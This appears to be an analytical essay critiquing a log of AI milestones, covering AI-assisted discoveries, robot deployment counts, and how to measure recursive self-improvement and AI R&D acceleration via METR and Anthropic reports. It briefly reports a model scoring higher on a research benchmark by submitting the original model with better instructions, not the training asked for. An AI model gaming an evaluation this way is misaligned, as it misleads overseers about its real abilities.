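The second candidate in Thompson's log has a 36-day orbit. Rishit Vora, a software engineer, found it with Claude, and its published test dates are 19 February and 3 May 2027. Thompson calls both finds planets before calling them candidates, and the difference matters. Wanderers' *volunteer AI agents searching the sky* reports another AI-assisted search that found 23 strong repeating signals among 1,998 stars, none of which was a new planet.

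송 (2026) reports in *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다* that amateurs using OpenAI's tools have since found 49 candidate exoplanets among 19 million stars, and that confirming them could take months or years. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that telescope time is scarce and that AI won't necessarily help to confirm planets. A log that counts candidates could therefore grow much faster than the number of known planets.

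### A Maya site and ten Erdős problems

In November 2026 Thompson logged a Maya site that AI agents had apparently discovered in Mexico. Pietro Miotti had run 48 agents overnight on public NASA laser scans of about 1,200 square kilometres of jungle. They picked out a hilltop with a plaza, an oval pyramid and a possible reservoir, and found no record of it in the literature or archives they searched. Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History replied that it didn't know the site either.

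On 11 November Thompson marked the entry as withdrawn. Archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, but the agents had missed the paper and the institute had not yet added the site to its register. Both checks had seemed sensible but relied on incomplete lists.

The result can't count as a new discovery, but it is still some evidence of ability. The earlier paper confirms that the site exists, and the agents evidently found it without using the paper, so they did this archaeological survey work correctly.

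The Erdős episode of October 2025 is a weaker case. GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, where "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. People at OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving the problems. According to Scientific American, the episode began when a mathematician named Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the problems and it replied with a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11.

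Finding those papers was useful, and often hard for people. Google's Gemini later found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had settled Erdős problem #1089 without anyone noticing. But finding a proof takes wide reading, not the ability to invent one. When a model writes out a proof without naming a source, it is difficult to tell whether the model invented it, because the training data may have included a similar argument. Tao noted in January 2026 that for most of the Erdős problems AI had solved before #728, someone later found a solution in the literature.

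Thompson's log has similar cases that he has not withdrawn. In August 2025 he counted a conjecture proved by Gemini Deep Think toward #5, although one of the links beside the entry is to a paper he labels "previously resolved". Another entry, for #4 and #5, records that an AI system called Gauss translated the strong Prime Number Theorem into Lean, but mathematicians had proved the theorem more than a century earlier. He lists both results in his table of 2025 discoveries.

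### Tao's record of AI contributions

Tao started a public page to track these claims more carefully. It groups AI contributions to Erdős problems by what the AI did. Solutions with no known predecessor are separate from those that turned out to resemble earlier work, and there are other categories for literature searches, joint work by people and AI, and translations of known proofs into Lean. The ten problems from October 2025 would count as literature searches, and Gauss's theorem as a translation.

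How a checklist groups discoveries changes what its total means. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, but most of that help was a kind of literature search. A reader who saw only the total would think AI had done far more new mathematics than it had.

Tao also gives several caveats. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some have stayed open mainly because few people have tried them. A problem's open status is provisional until someone has searched the literature properly. A loosely worded problem may have an easy solution that misses its point. People also tend to report an AI's successes and not its failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the page.

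Thompson and Tao both described the solution to #728, so their methods are easy to compare. Thompson's entry repeats Tao's judgment that AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously" and that the tools have improved. It omits that the AI had feedback on a first attempt and that people had located similar results with similar proofs. With those details included, the solution looks like a modest but real advance.

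In early 2026, AI's autonomous solutions tended to be short and to use standard techniques, while harder problems needed more human help. Tao's groups let readers see this pattern and why the unit distance conjecture was an exception in May, when a model solved that hard problem by itself.

Such a record would be harder to keep for biology or archaeology. Erdős problems are numbered and listed on a shared website, where a small community argues over each solution in public and can settle disagreements faster than researchers in most other fields. Quanta Magazine describes an exchange there in which Tao thought he had found a flaw in an argument by the mathematician van Doorn, who persuaded him within a few messages that the argument was correct.

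### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company says Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours from an initial prompt. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Beside one known enzyme, an agent noticed a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, arranged somewhat like those in CRISPR, the basis of a well-known gene-editing tool. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that infection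 with the virus produces short RNA copies of the repeats. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is, and there is no evidence that they edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks the more likely explanation is that people and earlier knowledge guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic denies learning from his conversations. It says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them.

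Outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, "one prompt" is a poor measure of how much people contributed. In another entry in Thompson's log, five investment researchers with almost no biology background used one 35-page prompt to have a Claude model design scorpion antivenom proteins. Experts can also contribute before anyone writes a prompt. Anthropic says a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

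People also disagree about what counts as a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what it does. Anthropic's best reply is that CRISPR began as an odd repeat that somebody noticed. Noticing it mattered, but gene editing came only after much more work. #6 requires a new theoretical concept, so a pattern with no known function seems to fall short, whoever found it.

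Thompson credits Claude with an autonomous discovery from a single prompt and counts it toward items #6 and #14, AI's ability to resolve most physical conditions. The entry quotes a favourable comment by the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang but does not mention Mestre or the other critics.

The division of work is clearer in the planet searches. Thompson writes that AI did most of the work on both candidates. Rabtsevich told Wright that he decided which tests to run and judged whether each result was strong enough. Both statements can be true, since those decisions take little time but can matter most. *A 36.34-day Sub-Neptune Candidate Transiting the Nearby K Dwarf TIC 402710280* (2026), the preprint on the other candidate, states that Claude wrote and debugged code, produced figures, searched the literature, and drafted and edited text, all under the author's direction. It also names two people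 who checked the dips independently, one of whom prompted a comparison with another set of brightness data.

### One material and 36 manuscripts

A result can be true, new and almost entirely the work of an AI, and still be weak evidence about superintelligence. MatterGen, the Microsoft materials model in Thompson's log, proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Researchers made the compound and found that its structure matched the prediction. But MatterGen has only 47 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

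Even a thousand more materials proposed by MatterGen would show nothing about AI's general ability. Its relevance to item #9 is also doubtful, because that item requires computing materials and the researchers wrote about batteries and fuel cells.

A single success by a general-purpose model isn't much better evidence, since the model may have happened to suit that problem. Successes by the same model in unrelated fields are stronger evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 deciphered a 370-year-old cryptogram by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart in August 2026, and a month later completed a particle physics calculation that specialists had been unable to complete.

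The broadest case in the log comes from the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who worked with 19 coauthors and used Claude Fable 5 to produce 36 manuscripts in 18 scientific fields within three months. No specialized model could have covered their range of subjects, which runs from particle physics to the turnover of tree species in a tropical forest. But Schwartz chose the projects from about 400 candidate problems that he considered "Claude-shaped", so the manuscripts show how many fields contain problems that suit Claude, but not what share of a field's problems it can solve.

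General models also use specialized ones, which makes it harder to assign credit. For the antivenom, Claude ran existing protein-design software on more than 300 graphics chips. That software supplied much of the skill in shaping proteins, while Claude read the literature, planned the work and emailed questions to a scientist at the manufacturer. It seems fair to count this as general ability, since people use specialized tools too, but someone without the same software might get much worse results from the same model.

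### 28,000 registered humanoids

Deployment items should be simpler to score because deployments can be counted. Item #33 requires one million fully autonomous humanoid robots in the workplace. China's 28,000 registered humanoids are 2.8% of that number, a little over five doublings away. The time needed to reach a million depends mostly on how fast factories can build them. The Chinese company XPeng is aiming for 1,000 robots a month. At that rate, one producer would need more than 80 years to build a million. Tesla's production line would need one year at its planned capacity, but Tesla expects to build at most a few thousand robots by the end of 2026.

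The bigger difficulty is that registration shows only that a robot exists. The Chinese system gives each robot a 29-character code and tracks it from production to scrapping, so a registered robot might be sorting parcels, standing in a showroom or waiting in a box. The total also doesn't show whether the robots act on their own or people control them remotely. The 28,000 robots span 200 models, an average of 140 each, which suggests that many models exist only in small batches.

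Some of the missing information probably exists, because the system also collects data on joint wear, battery status and performance. Its operators may be able to say how many of the robots work regularly, but the published total doesn't show this.

Hours worked would give a much clearer idea of scale than the number of robots registered. Agility Robotics reports that its Digit 4 humanoids have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites, about what 33 people would work in a year at 2,000 hours each.

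The number of hours robots run doesn't measure how much work they complete. Six AgiBot humanoids ran a Shanghai shop for 24 hours and logged 1,730 tasks, or one per robot every five minutes, but AgiBot has not published how many succeeded. Thompson estimates that another company's warehouse robots, which reach up to 85% of human efficiency, produce about 2.5 times a worker's daily output. This assumes that a robot works at its best speed 24 hours a day, with no time for charging or repairs.

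### Three companies for #22

Thompson has three entries for #22, the AI-run company valued at $1 billion:

| Company | What AI did | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Medvi | Code, marketing, customer service and analysis for a human founder | $1.8 billion in projected sales for 2026 |
| Lyzr | Contacted investors and answered their questions | About $500 million valuation |
| Andon Labs' café | Managed the café, including hiring | About $5,700 in sales in two weeks |

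Medvi, a telehealth start-up, looks closest to the target. Thompson logged it in April 2026 as "run almost entirely by AI" and on track to become a $1.8 billion company. But the $1.8 billion is a projection of annual sales, not an estimate of what the company is worth. Medvi may well have been worth a billion dollars, but the entry doesn't establish that. If investors pay 12 times annual profit, for example, a company with $1.8 billion in sales is worth about $1.08 billion if it keeps 5% of sales as profit, but only $432 million if it keeps 2%.

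Medvi also had a human in charge. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write software, produce advertisements and answer customers, but there is no sign that an AI decided what the company should sell or how to spend its money. Mona, the café's AI manager, had more authority in a far smaller business. "AI-run" could reasonably mean that AI does most of the work. Medvi might then qualify, but the item would measure how few employees a company needs.

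The New York Times corrected its story on 11 April. Thompson noted the correction, mentioned "some controversy" and added that "the facts remain". He didn't explain what the newspaper had corrected, so readers can't tell from the log whether the correction affects #22.

### When adoption runs ahead

Even a perfect count of robots or AI-run companies could mislead a reader about AI's abilities, because adoption often lags behind what AI can do. South Korea's industry ministry, for example, had to give special approval for a trial of just 20 humanoids that work beside people without safety fences. Published results also lag, so a log of recent news is partly a record of old models. When researchers reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's o3 had helped doctors diagnose 18 children with rare diseases, o3 was about 18 months old.

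People can also adopt a technology before it works well, because they buy what they expect to work. The company 1X put a $20,000 household humanoid on sale in October 2025. Almost a year later, Figure AI tested its own humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes, and the success rate was 56%, up from 9% for the previous version. Early buyers of the 1X robot may have wanted a novelty or hoped software updates would make it more useful.

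Governments and state companies can push adoption further ahead of capability. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, has set aside 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion) to buy roughly 8,500 robots in 2026, most of them for inspecting power lines and substations. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its government services and operations to AI agents within two years. If it does so, items #28 and #29, on government by AI, could look much closer to completion even if the agents are mediocre administrators.

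Price matters as well, since a robot that works more slowly than a person can still be worth buying if it is cheap and can work at night. Repeat orders would be better evidence of ability than first orders, because a company that has used a robot for a year knows how well it works.

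## Writing milestones that can be checked

People can argue about whether Medvi is "AI-run", or whether an odd row of DNA repeats is a discovery, because Thompson never wrote down what would settle the matter. A resolution criterion is a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether a milestone has been met. A complete one has six parts:

- the system or group it applies to
- a quantity that someone can measure
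- a threshold
- a deadline
- a source for the evidence
- a judge

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects well-known predictions about AI and gives each a written grading rule. One is a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The rule requires an AI built before the contest to score "at or above the gold-medal cutoff under competition conditions". The 2025 cutoff was 35 points out of 42, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored exactly 35, so even someone who had thought the bet absurd would have to accept the result.

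A precise rule can also measure the wrong thing. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said hospitals should therefore stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows the advice was bad, but it doesn't measure whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do.

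The same page also lists as missed Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is close to a forecast of superintelligence with a deadline, but "smarter" has no unit. Few people would dispute the verdict for 2025, but they could argue endlessly about a closer case. When Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, was among those who disagreed. She responded in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, by calling for clearer milestones.

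### Removing the humans

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) bases its definitions on a thought experiment about how far an industry's output would fall if all the people were removed. So far, it would always have fallen by 100%. Even in farming, where losing modern machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, the machines would produce nothing without farmers.

She sets three thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy) and applies each to two industries. One of them, AI production, covers everything needed to build and run AI, including chip factories and power plants.

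| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes some progress with no human researchers, however slowly | Machines keep producing with no human workers, however slowly |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Losing the AI would cut production more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster with no people | Production would rise with no people |

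Let $P$ be the pace of progress with people and AI together, $P_A$ the pace with AI alone, and $P_H$ the pace with people alone. Adequacy means $P_A > 0$, parity means $P_A > P_H$, and supremacy means $P_A > P$.

Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, or $P_A > 0.75P$. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and describes it as somewhat beyond parity. Whether it is beyond parity depends on how much AI adds to the company's pace. If AI doubles the pace, the company reaches parity when losing its people would slow it by 50%, so it meets the 25% threshold later. But if AI adds only a fifth, the company reaches parity when losing its people would slow it by no more than 17%, so it meets the 25% threshold first.

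Nobody can observe these quantities, which is a bigger problem. No company will fire its researchers as a test, and Cotra concedes that the first AI to reach adequacy might go unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to an AI that could barely do it. In April 2026 she expected that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed adequacy. A company could run a smaller test by taking people off one project for a month, but the agents would still benefit from everyone else's work.

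In the rest of the post on Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks supremacy in production would bring supremacy at any physical goal whose success an alien could confirm, such as terraforming a planet. If she is right, that milestone would cover several of the physical feats on Thompson's list.

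### Ten forecasts, scored early

In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions for the year, an easier and a harder one in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of December and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol:

| Category | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
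|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Not met, on track | Ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Making games | Two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Ten-hour text adventure as good as a game she names | Not met |
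| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Met | Paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

A strict scorer would count two tasks as met, and a generous one could count five. Cotra's probabilities implied an expected 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 successes by the end of the year. AI had reached that number more than four months early by the generous count, but was still three short by the strict one. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

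The hardest milestone for her to judge was writing, from scratch, a paper that "could get published" in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, so she assumed AI had met the milestone. When she announced this, several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, but added that poor writing might keep AI from strictly meeting the milestone even by December.

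The criterion "could get published" also has no designated judge. "A named journal has accepted it" would be easy to check, but mathematics journals can take a year or more to decide, so the result would apply to an old model. It would have been better to split the forecast into one item for the theorem and another for the explanation. The IMO forecast was already easy to check because the contest has a date and a marking scheme. Several AI systems got a perfect score of 42.

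### Rewriting #2

Thompson's second indicator, "Recursive code self-optimization achieved", has none of the six parts. On a plain reading, it requires an AI to improve its own code in a way that enables it to improve the code further.

One entry in Thompson's log fits the first half almost perfectly. In August 2026, xAI reported giving an early version of Grok 4.6 the code that serves the company's models to users. In five hours, Grok tried 297 possible optimizations and proposed seven changes. Three now run in production, where they speed up reading prompts by 3.1% and writing answers by 1.5%. Grok improved the code that runs it, but the recursive half is missing because faster answers don't make Grok a better programmer.

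Companies describe AI's contributions to its own development in favorable terms. In February, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself". Landymore wrote in *Creation Myth* that this was "not quite" the long-awaited sign of recursive self-improvement.

### Counting merged code

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude writes over 90% of the changes merged into its core codebase, with human guidance. This figure measures who writes the code, so it would be 100% if Claude wrote every change, even if a researcher supplied all the ideas.

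The amount of code has also grown. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what that might imply for research. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, and code output grows by a factor $M$ while nothing else speeds up, a standard economic model gives

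$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

where $U$ is the growth in a researcher's total output and $\beta$ is set at one half. The estimate barely changes if code is a poor substitute for the rest of the work or a good one.

This estimate depends on the new code being as useful as the old. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and $U$ is about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

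Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Kwa cites a rule of thumb under which a 2.83-fold gain for researchers speeds up research as a whole by

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

So even if every new line is as good as the old ones, eight times the code may mean less than twice the research.

### Tests of AI research

Anthropic's CoBench v2 consists of past AI research tasks that the company's staff solved. According to Thompson's log, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The report estimated that a model would need to score about 85% to fully replace the company's researchers.

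This comes close to a proper criterion because it has a quantity and a threshold, and Anthropic stated the threshold before any model reached it. But outsiders can't run the test, and the 85% is the company's own estimate. The test also uses past tasks that were already chosen, while much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing what to work on.

OpenAI's internal index of recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers tasks such as debugging research systems, running experiments and improving another model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5. The gain shows progress between the two models but not how far either is from replacing a researcher. OpenAI also had Sol carry out post-training, a late stage of training, on Luna, a smaller model that is not Sol's successor.

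Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) is an outside test with a similar name. Its four tasks are compressing text from Wikipedia, training a small language model, improving an AI judge, and improving an existing model's financial work. A score of 0.5 means matching a reference result, which may come from published research, human graders or another AI. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average, about 0.38. It scored 0.54 on training a small model, beating the published human result, but only 0.19 on improving the judge. Its judge agreed with human graders 78.7% of the time, while the two humans who agreed most with each other did so 93.6% of the time. The tasks are small, with 12 to 30 hours allowed for each, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do on projects that take a research team months.

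OpenAI has already declared that it met one of its own milestones. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the metrics and announced the result. It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, which measures how much the agents worked, not what they achieved.

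### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

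The main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a speedup of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included, so the verdict can depend on whether the evidence covers them.

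Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and removing it would cut the pace by 40%, to 1.2. This calculation estimates the loss from removing the AI, which is the reverse of Cotra's test. To reach parity, AI alone would need a pace above 1.2, and METR's estimate doesn't show whether it could achieve that.

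Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold speedup from the company's internal models. Such reports deserve caution. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. After another survey gave a fourfold speedup, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question it had asked staff.

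Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless finds the figure of 12 plausible. More computing power also improves models, so research advances might have to come two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She treats experiments and labour as equally important to those advances, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten. Under the rule that Kwa cites, a doubling requires a speedup of only about 3.5. The calculations differ partly because Kwa is doubling the pace of research, while Cotra is doubling how fast models' abilities grow.

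### A threshold at exactly two

Anthropic's written threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra summarizes it, is overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than, for instance, more computing power.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either, but it allowed Anthropic to report the threshold as unmet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible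 that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it. A better rule would have specified the calculation, or stated how likely a doubling had to be before the company reported one.

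Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered but not what they contained. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This arrangement is much better than a company assessing its own work, but Anthropic still controlled which evidence the public saw.

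### Five readings of the same evidence

Each row of this table is a reasonable way to interpret #2:

| Possible wording | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An AI speeds up the code that runs it, and its developer uses the result | Grok 4.6's three changes | Met |
| AI writes over 90% of the changes merged into a leading developer's core codebase | Anthropic's figure for Claude | Met |
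| A developer's progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | METR's estimate of about 2, with 1.3 to 3 as plausible values | Too close to call |
| A model reaches the score at which Anthropic thinks it could replace its researchers | 62.8% on CoBench v2, against about 85% | Not met as of August |
| The leading company could lose its technical staff and keep 75% of its pace | No direct test | Unknown |

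Small changes of wording matter too. If the third row required AI *alone* to double the pace, the milestone would be narrowly missed, because the increase would be 1.8 times by METR's central figures.

None of the five rows tests whether the improvement is recursive. This wording would:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system rewrites the code that its developer uses to train models, cutting the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on hidden text by at least 20%. No human chooses the ideas, edits the code or selects the results. The developer then uses the new code to train a successor with the same data and computing power as the original. In five paired trials with equal budgets, both systems search for further savings, and the successor finds a larger one every time. An outside evaluator picks the hidden text, supervises the trials and publishes the result, pass or fail.

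The paired trials test whether the first improvement made the system better at making improvements. If the two systems were equally good, the successor would win all five trials only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

None of the evidence above meets this standard. The nearest case in Thompson's log is a system from Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley. Its model trained itself on its own best work for two rounds and became better at running the process, but it learned from examples and did not rewrite its training code.

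The wording still has gaps. A developer would probably run the test on small models to keep costs down, and savings found there might not carry over to large ones. The wording also leaves out people and AI working together, which is what METR measured and may change the world sooner than AI alone. And passing wouldn't mean that progress would keep accelerating. If successive rounds saved 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, the total saving would level off at about 35%.

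### What exact wording costs

An AI can meet an exact criterion without doing what the criterion was meant to test. OpenAI built GDPval, an expensive test made of realistic job tasks, to measure how well AI can do people's work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the test's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. A smaller example comes from the post-training task in the Vals AI index, where Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions of a model, rejected both, and submitted the original with better instructions. This was sensible and within the rules, and it raised the score from 35.4% to 40.0%, but the training contributed nothing to the gain.

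Developers can also train a model on the kinds of problems a test contains, even if hiding the questions prevents it from memorizing the answers. xAI trained Grok 4.6 on tasks from its own model development, so a good score on similar tasks may overstate how well the model would handle unfamiliar research.

A list of exact milestones also tends to favour tasks that suit AI. Cotra notes that she chose her forecasts partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes the tasks easier for AI. Current training methods work well on tasks with a clear goal and a quick check, but judging which research question is worth a year's work has neither. Epoch AI has tried a broader list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. This list covers more of AI research, but the ratings depend on judgment, so two scorers could again disagree.

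Good wording won't stop people from changing their minds about what a milestone means. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a familiar cycle in which a test seems to require real intelligence until a machine passes it, as happened with chess. Sometimes people are right to change their minds, because the machine passed in a way nobody expected. A criterion written in advance at least lets people discuss whether AI passed separately from whether passing matters.

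A developer can also hold a capability back. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it said it had "deliberately limited" the abilities that most directly speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of Opus 5.5. If #2 depended on the abilities of released models, that decision could delay it, and readers of the list would see only that AI had not yet met the milestone.
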